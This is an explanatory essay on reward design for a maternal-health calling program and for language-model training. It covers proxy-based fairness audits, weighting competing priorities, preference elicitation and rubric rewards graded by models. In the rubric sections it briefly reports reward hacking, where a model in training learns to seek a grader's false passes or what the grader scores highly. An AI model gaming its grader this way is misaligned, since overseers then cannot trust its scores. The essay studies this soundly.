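The auditor knows that the fourth lender in the earlier table approved 77 of the 100 applicants in the high-income neighborhood, where 70 applicants belong to group A. At most 30 of those approved can come from group B, so between 47 and 70 come from group A. In the low-income neighborhood, the lender approved 23 of 100 applicants, and between 0 and 23 of them come from group A. Group A therefore has between 47 and 93 of the lender's 100 approvals, and group B has the rest. The gap could be anywhere from −6 to +86 points.

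The range includes the true gap (30), both earlier estimates (54 and 22), and zero. More applicants in the same proportions would not narrow it. To narrow it, the auditor needs either a proxy that better predicts group or outcome, or an additional assumption. The weighted estimate assumes that neighbors from both groups fare alike. If the proxy predicts either group or outcome perfectly, the range shrinks to a single value, as it does for the second lender, whose decisions depend only on the neighborhood.

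Kallus and colleagues calculated such ranges for a sample of 14,903 mortgage applications, using county, income or both as proxies. All the ranges were wide, and each included both the true gap and zero. Adding income to county barely helped.

Better proxies gave clearer answers in a study of 4,891 patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies widely. Researchers tested whether a dosing algorithm was equally likely to recommend a high dose to patients of each race who needed one. Using genetic variants related to both race and the correct dose as proxies, they found that the algorithm was less likely to recommend a high dose to Asian patients who needed one than to other patients who did. Even after adding the patients' other medications, they couldn't tell whether it did better for White or Black patients. A proxy that narrows the range by predicting race well also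 threatens privacy, because using it comes close to recording race.

### What American law allows

The law partly explains why auditors rely on proxies. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B bar American lenders from discriminating by race. For most loans other than mortgages, they also generally bar lenders from collecting applicants' race, though lenders may invite applicants to volunteer it for compliance checks, according to Chen and colleagues. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires lenders to collect it for mortgages, so researchers test their methods on mortgage data.

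Regulators have inferred race instead of collecting it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used BISG in a 2013 case against Ally Bank over car loans, which settled for $98 million. Republican congressional staff later called the analysis "junk science." Chen and colleagues note that regulators may use inferred race to check for disparate impact but that lenders may not use it to make decisions. A lender that put a BISG score in its reward function would therefore break that rule.

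Insurance rules have also moved toward inferring protected attributes. A 2021 Colorado law bars insurers from using outside consumer data or algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate. A 2023 draft regulation under that law would have life insurers estimate applicants' race with BIFSG every year and investigate any large, statistically significant gap. Xin and colleagues still described it as a draft in March 2026. New York's 2024 Insurance Circular Letter No. 7 encourages insurers to test for such gaps and lets them infer protected attributes by accepted statistical methods. The regulator doesn't expect them to collect more data for these tests. After the North Carolina results, Xin and colleagues recommend treating such tests as a diagnostic tool, not a definitive measure of discrimination, which seems right.

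These rules don't determine what ARMMAN may do in India. ARMMAN has chosen not to collect data on caste or religion, which Behari and colleagues describe as constitutionally protected and sensitive.

### A bonus for speaking Hindi

One of Behari and colleagues' test sentences asks for a slight focus on "those who speak Hindi." Its reference reward is

$$R = 0.1\,s + 2\,s\,h$$

where h is 1 if the mother speaks Hindi and 0 if she doesn't. The language model found this feature easily. Every first draft included it, for a perfect recall of 1.00, but that score doesn't show which other characteristics the feature brings with it.

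Behari and colleagues write that language is "an important characteristic indicating ethnicity" in the Indian subcontinent. The same formula can therefore fit either of the two cases at the start of this section. If a manager wants to reach an ethnic group that the program has neglected, Hindi is a deliberate proxy, and the manager should ask how many of the group's members speak another language. If ARMMAN has just hired several Hindi-speaking health workers, the manager cares about language itself, and any preference by ethnicity is a side effect. Another test sentence favors middle-aged Marathi speakers, so different requests could favor different ethnic groups without naming any.

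The term may affect caste and religious groups as well. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 200 of 1,000 enrolled women belong to a religious minority. Forty of them speak Hindi, as do 360 of the other 800. The average value of a week's listening is then

$$\text{minority: } 0.1 + 2 \times \frac{40}{200} = 0.5 \qquad \text{others: } 0.1 + 2 \times \frac{360}{800} = 1.0$$

On average, listening by women outside the minority counts for twice as much as listening by women in it, even though the formula doesn't include religion. If women in the minority were more likely to speak Hindi, their listening would count for more instead. ARMMAN's data don't include religion, so they can't be used to determine which is true.

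The effect on calls could be larger or smaller than the effect on rewards, since the policy also depends on how much a call would change each woman's listening. Suppose the system calls 100 of the 400 Hindi speakers and 60 of the 600 other women. If an outside survey gave the religious makeup of each language group, ARMMAN could calculate bounds on the gap in call rates between the religious minority and other women, but they would be almost useless here. The minority's call rate could be anywhere from 0% to 50%, so other women's rate could be anywhere from 20 points higher to 42.5 points lower.

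A weighted estimate gives call rates of 13% for the minority and about 17% for the others. The estimate assumes that religion is unrelated to calls among women who speak the same language. This assumption is doubtful because the system also uses income, schooling and phone ownership, all of which may vary with religion.

Chen and colleagues point out that the weighted estimate is unbiased in large samples if the proxies include every input to the decision. This helps when auditing a machine, because its inputs can be known. ARMMAN knows what its system uses to choose whom to call, so it could in principle meet this condition for calls. It could not meet it for listening, which depends on many things that nobody records.

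### What ARMMAN could do

ARMMAN could ask every woman for her caste and religion, which would allow a direct comparison. But Kallus and colleagues note that people often withhold their race from health organizations for fear of discrimination, and the same fear could keep some women from enrolling. The answers could also cause harm if they leaked or if someone later used them to choose whom to call.

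A random sample would avoid much of this. ARMMAN could ask 1,000 women, explain that answering is voluntary, and keep the answers away from the system that draws up the call list. With the invented call rates above, that sample would estimate the difference between the groups to within about 5 points either way, while the bounds leave a range of more than 60 points. Women who decline to answer may differ from the rest, so the real uncertainty would be somewhat larger. A trusted third party could hold the answers, link them to the call records and report only the totals. Xin and colleagues cite British government work that recommends such intermediaries.

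If ARMMAN can't ask anyone, it can publish the bounds along with any narrower estimate and the assumption behind it. If the range includes large gaps in both directions, ARMMAN at least can't claim that the reward is neutral.

ARMMAN could also drop the Hindi term. That makes sense if nobody can justify it, but if Hindi speakers are missing calls they need, dropping the term leaves them without help. The rest of the formula wouldn't become neutral either, because terms for income, schooling or phone ownership may also favor some castes and religions. ARMMAN would still need the sample to find out whether they do.

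## Setting weights between competing priorities

After ARMMAN has chosen the terms of a reward function, someone has to decide how much each one counts. The usual form is a weighted sum,

$$R = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

where each x is a measured term and each w is its weight. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change how outcomes rank, so 0.1s + 2sp and s + 20sp express the same priority. Only the ratios between weights matter, and a ratio means nothing until the units and ranges of the terms are fixed.

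### What a weight means

The simpler epidemic reward in Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' experiments includes these two penalties:

$$-10\,C - 0.1\,L$$

In the objective −10C − 0.1L, C is the share of the population in critical condition, and L is the strictness of the rules, from 0 for no restrictions to 1 for the strictest lockdown. One percentage point of the population in critical condition lowers the score by 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, the same as the strictest lockdown, although the weights seem to make health count 100 times as much as freedom. If the simulator recorded C in percentage points, the same priority would be written −0.1C − 0.1L, with equal weights. If a programmer changed the units but left the weight at 10, one percentage point would lower the score as much as 100 steps of the strictest lockdown.

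The range of each term also matters. Suppose C stays between 0 and 0.001 under every realistic policy, while L ranges from 0 to 1. The health penalty then varies by at most 0.01 per step and the lockdown penalty by 0.1, so the lockdown penalty mostly determines how policies rank, despite its smaller weight. A designer can divide each term by its range, so that its weight represents the value of moving from the worst level to the best. The weight is then right only for the range the designer assumed.

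ARMMAN's terms all count weeks of listening, so they already share a unit. Equal weights still don't produce equal benefits, because the policy favors the group whose listening responds more to calls. If staff want both low-income and older women to benefit, the weights give them only indirect control over that result.

### Scoring each clause separately

In *Balancing Act*, Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024) designed a system called the Social Choice Language Model, which compares results directly. The name comes from social choice theory, which studies how to combine many voters' preferences into one decision. The system treats drafted reward functions as the candidates and the clauses of the request as the voters. For example, "Prioritize low-income beneficiaries and older beneficiaries" has two clauses and therefore two voters.

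A language model first drafts 20 candidates, four in each of five rounds, in much the same way as in the DLM, where the language model also picks the winner. Verma and colleagues found that the model sometimes picked a candidate that another one beat on both clauses, and sometimes one that helped one group a lot and harmed the other. They therefore gave the choice to a separate component, which scores every candidate on every clause and then applies a rule the user selected.

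To score a candidate, the system uses a separate reward function for each clause, also drafted by the language model. It simulates the candidate's policy and totals the results under each clause's reward. These totals can have very different scales, since one clause's draft might use weights of 2 and 20 and the other's 0.1 and 1, so the system converts each total into a percentage change from the total under ARMMAN's existing reward. In a version that takes less computation, a language model is given the candidate and its simulated results and rates the candidate from 1 to 5 on each clause.

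### Three rules, three winners

The rules all come from one formula, the *generalized mean*. For a candidate with positive scores s₁ to s_l on the l clauses, it is

$$f_p = \left(\frac{s_1^p + s_2^p + \dots + s_l^p}{l}\right)^{1/p}$$

where the user chooses p, which can be at most 1. At p = 1 this is the ordinary average, so the candidate with the largest sum wins. As p approaches 0, the formula approaches the geometric mean, and the largest product wins. As p falls toward minus infinity, only the lowest score counts. Economists call these the utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian rules. With three invented candidates, each rule has a different winner:

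| Scores on the two clauses | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 1 | **10** | 9 | 1 |
| 6 and 3 | 9 | **18** | 3 |
| 4 and 4 | 8 | 16 | **4** |

The first candidate wins for any p above about 0.7, and the third for any p below −1. Like choosing a weight, choosing p is therefore a decision about fairness, but few health workers will have an opinion about the right exponent.

Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, suggest showing staff a short list of policies instead. Their method looks for a small set that contains a nearly best policy for every value of p. In a test on ARMMAN data, a single policy came within 8% of the best for every p, and the better of two came within 2%. In a simulated disaster-relief problem, a single policy fell up to 29% short, and the better of two fell up to 10% short. Being within 2% on the formula doesn't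 guarantee similar treatment for any particular group, so Kim and colleagues also chart what each policy does for women of each age and level of schooling, which staff can discuss without knowing what p is.

Errors in the scores can also change the winner. Verma and colleagues assume that each recorded score lies between α times the true score and 1/α times it, and prove that the chosen candidate's true generalized mean is then below the best one's by at most a fraction

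$$1 - \alpha^2$$

With α = 0.9, the loss is at most 19%. In the worst case, the best candidate is worth 100 but is recorded as 90, and another candidate worth 81 is also recorded as 90.

The guarantee is weak for small gains. If a true gain of 1% appears as 3%, α is at most 1/3, and the bound rises to 89%. The guarantee also requires positive scores, but percentage changes can be negative. The product of two losses is positive, so applying the product rule directly to the changes could favor a candidate because it harmed both groups. Scoring a 10% loss as 0.9 instead of −0.1 would avoid this.

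### The test with double requests

Verma and colleagues tested the system in simulations of 2,100 mothers over 12 weeks, with 210 calls a week. They wrote 12 requests with two priorities each, covering every pairing of high or low age, income and schooling, and ran each request on 15 versions of the problem. ARMMAN's records supplied the data on how much mothers listened when they weren't called. Real calls were too rare to give good estimates of their effect, so the researchers generated those effects artificially.

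The table shows the average change in listening over the 180 runs for each favored group, compared with ARMMAN's existing reward. The researchers took "low" and "high" to mean the lowest and highest brackets.

| Method | Changes for the two groups, added | Change for the group that did worse |
|---|---|---|
| One draft, no revision | −0.9% | −7.3% |
| DLM | 6.2% | −5.3% |
| Simulated scores, sum | 21.5% | 2.2% |
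| Simulated scores, product | 20.6% | 2.1% |
| Simulated scores, minimum | 11.5% | 2.1% |
| Model's ratings, sum | 8.7% | −6.5% |
| Model's ratings, product | −0.7% | −9.9% |
| Model's ratings, minimum | 8.2% | −1.6% |

Simulated scores clearly helped. Under the DLM, one of the two groups the request was meant to favor typically listened less than before. Verma and colleagues write that the version that uses the model's ratings also beats the earlier methods. With the product rule, however, that version did worse than the DLM on both measures.

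The minimum rule is meant to protect the group that does worse, but it did so no better than the sum rule and gave up almost half of the combined gain. One likely reason is that the rule maximized the scores from the drafted clause rewards, while the test counted listening in a single extreme bracket. When the researchers counted the two most extreme brackets instead, the group that did worse gained 0.3% under the minimum rule and lost 1.2% under the sum rule.

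With the three most extreme brackets, even the best version had a negative combined change, at −0.4% under the minimum rule and −3.4% under the sum rule. The same reward functions therefore helped the favored groups under one reading of "low" and harmed them under another, and no rule for balancing two clauses can fix this when one of them lacks a threshold.

### Side effects on everyone else

Giving more calls to one group means giving fewer to another. In one of Verma and colleagues' simulations, a request to prioritize low-income women also reduced listening among highly educated women, whom the request didn't mention. A user who sees only the results by income wouldn't notice this drop.

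They measured such shifts with the *earth mover's distance*, which treats the listening in each bracket as a pile of earth. The distance is the least work needed to turn one row of piles into another, where work is the amount moved times how far it moves. Suppose women with little, medium and much schooling account for 30%, 40% and 30% of listening under the existing reward, and 40%, 40% and 20% under a new one. To get from the first row to the second, 10% of listening must move two brackets, from much schooling to little, so the distance is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. A simple count of changed shares would not show that the listening moved from one end of the scale to the other.

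The researchers then tried two ways of preventing shifts in features that a request didn't mention. They added an instruction to the DLM's prompts, and they gave the Social Choice Language Model an extra clause for each of those features, scored by the earth mover's distance. They tested both on the 12 double requests and six single ones.

| Method | Combined change for favored groups | Unintended shift |
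|---|---|---|
| DLM, priorities only | 6.8% | 0.302 |
| DLM, asked in words to avoid shifts | −0.3% | 0.276 |
| Separate scores, priorities only | 13.1% | 0.316 |
| Separate scores, with clauses against shifts | 15.4% | 0.099 |

Instructing the language model in words to limit side effects barely reduced them and wiped out the gain for the favored groups. Separate scoring cut the shift by more than two thirds. The comparison somewhat favors separate scoring, because that method selected candidates by the same distance the test measured. Still, the language model was given the simulated results for every bracket and couldn't use them to follow the instruction. The model was an early Gemini Pro, and current models might do better.

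The favored groups also gained more, which is odd because adding demands normally makes the original ones harder to meet. Each of the two figures has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so the increase may be due to chance.

The extra clauses bring back the problem of scales. As Verma and colleagues describe it, a 20% gain for a favored group enters the sum as 0.2, while the scores for side effects run from 0 for the worst candidate in the pool to 1 for the best. Avoiding side effects can then easily outweigh the priority. These scores also depend on which candidates are in the pool. If three candidates have shifts of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the first two score 1 and 0.5. If a fourth candidate with a shift of 1.1 is added, the first two score 1 and 0.9, which could change the winner even though neither of those two candidates has changed.

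The number of clauses also affects the balance between a priority and its side effects. A request about income alone gets one clause for the priority and two against shifts in age and schooling. Users can correct for this by weighting each clause, but then they are choosing weights again. They also have to decide which side effects they mind. Poor women tend to have less schooling, so favoring them will probably shift listening toward women with less schooling. The clauses can protect only groups that the data identify, which in this experiment were defined by age, income and schooling.

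Total listening can also fall. With priorities only, the rewards selected using the separate scores reduced it by 5.4% on average. Adding a clause for total listening cut the loss to 3.9%, but it also lowered the combined gain for the favored groups from 13.1% to 8.9%.

### Learning weights from comparisons

People who can't name a weight can often say which of two outcomes they prefer. Shi and Knox use such answers as the last step of their method. They write the reward of a whole trajectory as a weighted sum of its features. If someone prefers trajectory A to trajectory B, the weights must satisfy

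$$w \cdot (x_A - x_B) \ge 0$$

and the method discards all weights that don't.

Suppose ARMMAN wants two weights, w₁ for a week of listening by one of the poorest mothers and w₂ for a week by anyone else. Only the ratio matters, so let them add up to 1. At the start, w₁ could be anything from 0 to 1.

A manager first compares two imagined results. In A, the poorest mothers listen for 200 weeks in total and the others for 400. In B, the figures are 150 and 450. The manager prefers A, so 50w₁ is at least 50w₂, and w₁ must be at least 1/2. The manager then compares A with C, where the figures are 150 and 550, and prefers C. So 150w₂ is at least 50w₁, and w₁ can't be more than 3/4. After these two answers, a week of listening by one of the poorest mothers counts for one to three times as much as a week by any other mother. This range excludes the 21 to 1 ratio in Behari and colleagues' reference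 reward.

Each question halved the remaining range because its two results would be equally good if the weight were at the range's midpoint. With more weights, the remaining possible values form a many-sided region, and the method generates a pair of trajectories whose comparison splits the region through its center. For a fixed precision, the number of questions needed to set n weights grows roughly in proportion to n log n, so a reward with a handful of terms might need a few dozen.

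Shi and Knox consider it an advantage that the answers can never conflict, since every question concerns a point that earlier answers left open. But this also means that the method can't detect a mistake. If the manager misreads the first question and picks B, w₁ can never rise above 1/2, and even careful later answers only push the estimate up toward 1/2. Asking some questions twice would take more time but would show how reliable the answers are.

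EARS, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' method, also asks about imagined trajectories. It draws each feature at random from the range that the language model guessed earlier, then looks for a pair on which the surviving weights disagree most. The two trajectories differ in at most two features, because the researchers suspect that such pairs are easier to judge. One version discards weights as above. Another assumes that judges make mistakes, more often when two outcomes are close:

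$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot (x_A - x_B)}}$$

It then searches for the weights that make the whole set of answers most likely, so one wrong answer no longer rules out the right weights. In the experiments with the reference reward as judge, the first version used 1,000 answers and the second 2,000, which is far more than a health official would give.

### Judging impossible outcomes

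Neither method has been tested with a human judge. Shi and Knox report no experiment, and the judge in EARS was either the reference reward or Gemini 3. People may find the questions harder, because the features of an imagined trajectory can contradict each other. For example, if the features include how strict a lockdown is and how often the rules change, random draws can produce an epidemic in which the lockdown is at its strictest throughout but the rules constantly change.

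A formula can easily score that case, but a person might refuse to answer, or might invent an explanation and judge that instead. For example, a health worker who reads that listening doubled among the poorest mothers and fell to zero among everyone else may conclude that the phone network failed and base their answer on that. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether stakeholders can reason about such cases and call for a study with experts in the field. Shi and Knox suggest rounding the numbers and moving the trajectories closer to familiar ones. Both changes can move the question away from the best cut, so each answer may rule out fewer weights.

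The questions may also influence the answers. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly form their preferences through interaction rather than simply revealing them. A manager who has never compared poor mothers with others may form a view during the first few questions, so a different question order could lead to different weights.

A further problem arises when the manager can't choose. Shi and Knox's method requires a preference for one side. EARS accepts a tie but treats it as exact equality. If the manager had been unable to choose on the second question and the system had recorded a tie, it would have set w₁ to exactly 3/4.

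### Values without an exchange rate

Philosophers use the *small improvement test* to check whether two options are equally good when someone can't choose between them. If A and C were equally good, a slight improvement to C, such as five more weeks of listening, would make it better than A. If the manager still can't choose, the two weren't equal. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, applies this test to Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and caring for his mother. A slightly better chance of helping the resistance wouldn't settle the matter for him. Options like these are *incommensurable*, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equal. A weighted sum can't represent this because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

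Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to single scales partly for this reason. They also object that preferences are a poor basis for values. A preference records that someone would choose A over B but not why, and people's reasons determine what they would want in a new situation. Two managers could favor the poorest for different reasons, give the same answers and get the same weights, yet disagree once the poorest stopped dropping out. Yet *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a 2026 review of 94 papers, found that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in.

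Keeney recommends asking people for their reasons before asking them for comparisons. This answers much of the second objection, because the reasons then determine which features the comparisons use. Incommensurability is harder to answer. A minority of philosophers hold that in every hard choice, either one option is better or the two are equal, and people don't know which. On that view, the right weights exist, and people could find them by answering more questions. Wang disagrees, arguing that Sartre's student would still be torn even if he knew exactly what would follow from each choice.

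A more practical reply is that ARMMAN has to draw up a call list anyway, and people can dispute a written weight. That doesn't show that the weight is correct, because someone who has to choose between two incommensurable options can pick one without believing it is better.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves accept a single scale for narrow tasks where people willingly make trade-offs, such as buying groceries or planning a trip. They exclude sharp moral dilemmas. Drawing up a call list is a narrow task, but choosing between a very poor mother and an older one with a riskier pregnancy might be such a dilemma.

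They also list alternatives to the weighted sum. A *lexicographic* order ranks options by one value and uses a second only to break ties, so ARMMAN would give up any amount of listening among other women for one more week of listening among the poorest. A constraint is less extreme. ARMMAN could, for example, give at least 30% of the calls to the poorest mothers and then maximize total listening. Someone still has to choose the percentage, but a share of calls is easier to discuss than a weight. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' broader proposal is to align systems with the norms of a social role instead of with preferences. But a health worker's role includes helping both the poorest and those at greatest medical risk, so the same conflict can recur.

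Another option is to use a range of values. The manager's two answers put the ratio between 1 and 3. A plan that gains 30 weeks among the poorest and loses 20 among the others is better at every ratio in between. A plan that gains 30 and loses 60 is worse at a ratio of 1 and better at 3, so the system should refer it to the staff. Since training needs a single formula, ARMMAN could train one policy at each end of the range and one in the middle, and have staff compare the results for each group.

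Wang describes something similar for liver transplants. Researchers simulated hundreds of allocation rules, discarded those that another rule beat on every measure, and left policymakers to choose among the rest. The method doesn't identify which of the remaining choices are hard, since a rule that saves many lives at a trivial extra cost and a cheaper rule that saves far fewer would both remain. People have to work that out themselves, which takes time. ARMMAN's staff could review their policies every few months. A self-driving car, which typically picks its path by a weighted sum of safety, comfort and progress, has to choose again at every moment, so its engineers set the weights in advance. According to Wang, they tune the weights in test scenarios, and nobody claims that the results are a defensible ethical judgment about risk.

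## Objectives written as rubrics and graded by a model

A weighted sum needs terms that a computer can count, such as ARMMAN's weeks of listening. Nobody can count the helpfulness of a written answer to a mother's medical question. In mathematics and programming, developers can train a language model by comparing its answer with the correct one or by running its code. Most other requests allow no such check, so developers increasingly use a *rubric*, a list of written criteria with points. One language model often writes the rubric, another grades each answer against it, and the weighted total becomes the reward.

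### From a checklist to a number

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a small model this way on about 20,000 medical questions. For each question, GPT-4o read a reference answer and drafted a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria, labeling each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The reward for an answer y to a question x is

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

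where c_j is 1 if the grader decides that the answer meets criterion j and 0 if not, and w_j is the criterion's weight. The researchers set the weights by hand at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. They worded the pitfalls so that an answer earns the points by avoiding the mistake.

Suppose a woman who is seven months pregnant writes that she has had a severe headache and blurred vision since yesterday. These can be signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure. The table applies an invented rubric to two answers.

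| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her to go to a hospital today | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Names preeclampsia as a possible cause | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Asks about swelling in her face or hands | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Avoids suggesting a painkiller and waiting | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| **Reward** | | **1.9 / 2.9 = 0.66** | **1.9 / 2.9 = 0.66** |

In training, the model writes several answers to the same question, and the algorithm makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The algorithm would treat answers A and B as equally good, even though A could save her life and B is an informative reply that leaves her at home.

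Gunjal and colleagues got their best results by having the grader read the whole rubric and give one rating from 1 to 10, instead of using the formula. This avoids setting weights by hand but hides how much each criterion counted. They tested this version on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical test with rubrics written by physicians. Models trained on drafted rubrics scored 35.9%, about the same as models trained on physicians' rubrics (34.8%). When the rubrics were drafted without reference answers, the score fell to 32.0%, and with no rubric it was 23.9%. A good reference answer probably supplies much of the detail that the request alone lacks. But GPT-4o-mini graded both the training and the test, so some of the gain may come from learning what that grader scores highly.

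### Two instruments

The reward in this method comes from two measuring instruments, the rubric and the grader. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) treats them as separate parts of the system. Either can be wrong while the other is right.

Suppose a third answer tells the woman to see a doctor if the headache gets worse, and meets only the last criterion. It should score 0.9 / 2.9 = 0.31. If the grader counts "see a doctor if it gets worse" as "go to a hospital today," the answer gets 0.66. A better grader would avoid that error. But the rubric has no criterion for whether she can understand the answer, so even a perfect grader could give full marks to a reply full of medical terms in a language she reads poorly.

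Even with an imperfect rubric, developers can check a grader by comparing its verdicts with other verdicts on the same criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for 1,000 medical and 1,000 science questions, using the majority vote of a reference panel as the standard. It counts false passes separately from false failures, which is useful because a model in training can learn to seek out false passes.

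### Checking the rubric before using it

Psychologists have ways to check the content of a test before anyone takes it. In 1975, C. H. Lawshe proposed asking a panel of experts whether each item is essential. If n of N experts say yes, the item's *content validity ratio* is

$$\text{CVR} = \frac{n - N/2}{N/2}$$

Four votes out of five give 0.6, and two out of five give −0.2.

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) applies this ratio and 16 other measures to rubrics, and lists nine ways a rubric can fail. Three make grading unreliable: subjective wording, criteria with nothing definite to check, and criteria that combine several demands. The other six affect what the rubric measures. It may omit criteria, include irrelevant ones, repeat some, allow only one way of doing the task, reward answers that only look right, or weight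 criteria wrongly. Missing and irrelevant criteria are the two faults that Messick described in educational tests.

To see which faults the measures could detect, Aich and colleagues damaged copies of 60 expert-written rubrics for office and programming tasks in known ways. Irrelevant criteria were easy to detect because they lowered the average content validity ratio. Missing criteria were harder to detect. When the researchers deleted half of a rubric, the average ratio for the remaining criteria stayed about the same. The damage showed in the number of criteria, but a developer who has only the shorter rubric doesn't know how many there should be. Merging several criteria into one raised a measure of relevance because a broad criterion covers more of the task, although it is harder to grade.

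A simple statistical classifier that used all 17 measures identified the type of damage correctly 75% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8, reading the rubrics, was correct 57% of the time and recognized only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound. The comparison favors the classifier, which used the differences between each damaged rubric and its undamaged original, information that Claude did not see and a developer would not have.

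Aich and colleagues also report that 10 of 48 experts' rubrics tended to put more weight on criteria that their panel considered less essential. But GPT-5.5 played all five members of the panel, in roles such as cardiologist and documentation auditor, so the finding shows a disagreement between human experts and a language model, and the experts may be right. More worryingly, because the score is a weighted sum, a fatal omission can lower it as little as a missing detail does when the rubric is long. On average, an answer could fail one criterion that the panel considered essential, meet all the others, and keep up to 95% of the score.

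### Estimating quality instead of adding points

A student who solves the hardest problem on an exam has probably understood more than one who solves only the easiest. *Item response theory*, the statistics behind many standardized tests, builds on this idea by estimating a person's ability from the whole pattern of right and wrong answers. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, apply it to rubrics and call the result Rubric Response Theory. An answer has a single quality z, and the chance that it meets criterion j is

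$$P_j(z) = \Phi\big(a_j(z - b_j)\big)$$

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The criterion's *difficulty*, b_j, is the quality at which an answer has a 50% chance of meeting it. Its *discrimination*, a_j, determines how steeply that chance rises with quality. A small neural network, updated during training, predicts both numbers from the wording of the question and the criterion.

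The reward is the quality that best explains the grader's verdicts:

$$\hat{z} = \arg\max_z \left[\sum_{\text{met}} \ln P_j(z) + \sum_{\text{not met}} \ln\big(1 - P_j(z)\big) - \frac{z^2}{2\sigma^2}\right]$$

The last term represents the assumption that most answers are close to average, with a spread of σ.

Answers A and B earned equal points, but this model can separate them. Suppose σ is 1, every discrimination is 1, and the difficulties are as follows.

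| Criterion | Difficulty | Chance that an average answer meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Go to a hospital today | −1 | 84% |
| Names preeclampsia | 0 | 50% |
| Asks about swelling | 1 | 16% |
| Avoids painkiller and waiting | −1 | 84% |

The estimated quality is then −0.19 for answer A and 0.31 for answer B. B scores higher because it meets the two harder criteria, although it doesn't refer the woman to a hospital.

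Now suppose the hospital criterion separates good answers from bad ones sharply, with a discrimination of 2. An average answer meets it 98% of the time, so failing it is strong evidence of a poor answer. The estimates become −0.23 for A and −0.34 for B, so A ranks higher.

Neither calculation uses the weight of 1.0. Both depend on how much the missing advice reveals about the answer's overall quality, not on how much harm the omission could do. If sending patients to a hospital had little connection with the other criteria, it would have little influence in the model, however many lives depended on it.

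### Results, and one shared quality

Yazdani and colleagues trained the model Qwen3.5-4B on four sets of questions, with GPT-5.5 as the grader. Averaged over the four sets, its answers met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria than after training with added points. On the harder medical and science criteria, the gain was 2.8 to 5.6 points. With two other models, the average differences were −0.2 and +0.1 points. Each setting had only one training run, so chance may explain part of the 1.7-point gain.

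The reduction in grading is more persuasive. Difficulty and discrimination also predict which criteria will be most informative about the current answers, so the system can grade those first. When it graded only half the criteria, the average score was within 0.1 points of the score from ordinary training with full grading.

Discrimination, which decided between answers A and B, made almost no difference in another test. The researchers hid one verdict at a time and predicted it from the others. They measured how often a passed criterion received a higher predicted chance of passing than a failed one, where guessing would give 50%. The full model scored 79.5%, and a version with every discrimination fixed at 1 scored 79.4%. Averaging the other verdicts gave 69.3%.

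The method assumes that all the criteria indicate one shared quality, so a better answer is more likely to meet each of them. In the terms used earlier for proxies, it treats the criteria as reflective. Adding up points suits formative criteria, which are the ingredients of a good answer, and many rubrics contain these. For example, if one criterion asks for a full explanation and another for fewer than 100 words, a more thorough answer is less likely to meet the second. Yazdani and colleagues limit their claims to rubrics with one shared quality and suggest modeling several qualities where criteria conflict.

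Their data partly support the assumption. The estimated quality accounted for 73% to 85% of the statistical dependence between pairs of criteria, and the rest was concentrated among criteria with similar wording, which suggests duplication. But when the researchers predicted which answers would meet each individual criterion, the predictions scored only 65.8%. The criteria share something, but the verdict on each one seems to depend mostly on factors specific to that criterion.

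For the pregnant woman, a plain rule would work better than either method: no answer gets a good score unless it sends her to a hospital. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) includes such rules in rubrics for *agents*, language models that use tools such as email or file systems. An agent that breaks one of these rules receives a penalty score for that whole part of the rubric.

### What agreement shows

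*RUBAS* also provides evidence on how reliable model-written rubrics are. GPT-5.1 writes a rubric for each task, and ordinary code checks nearly every criterion, such as whether the agent used a forbidden tool. The figures therefore mostly reflect the rubric and include little error from a model grader.

For 200 tasks, Loye and colleagues had GPT-5.1 draft the rubric five times and used each draft to score the same eight attempts at the task. On a scale from −1 to 1, the scores from two drafts for the same task differed by 0.12 on average. People also revised one set of the drafts, which changed the scores by 0.11, about as much as having GPT-5.1 write a new draft.

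Loye and colleagues take these figures as support for using GPT-5.1's rubrics in training. The difference of 0.12 is only 6% of the scale, but it combines a difference between drafts of 0.07 on harmful tasks, which were half of the set, with one of 0.17 on sensitive tasks, which are legitimate but risky. The figures also compare scores averaged over the eight attempts, while training depends on how scores differ between those attempts. Two rubrics could give the same average and rank the attempts in opposite orders.

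The revised rubrics are also not an independent standard, because the reviewers started from GPT-5.1's drafts. This helps explain why GPT-5.1's rubrics came closer to them than those from Gemini 3 Pro (0.13) or Qwen3.5 (0.14). Even so, the reviewers found that all three models wrote lenient rubrics, which produced higher scores than the revised ones in most cases. Combining the three would have preserved that leniency.

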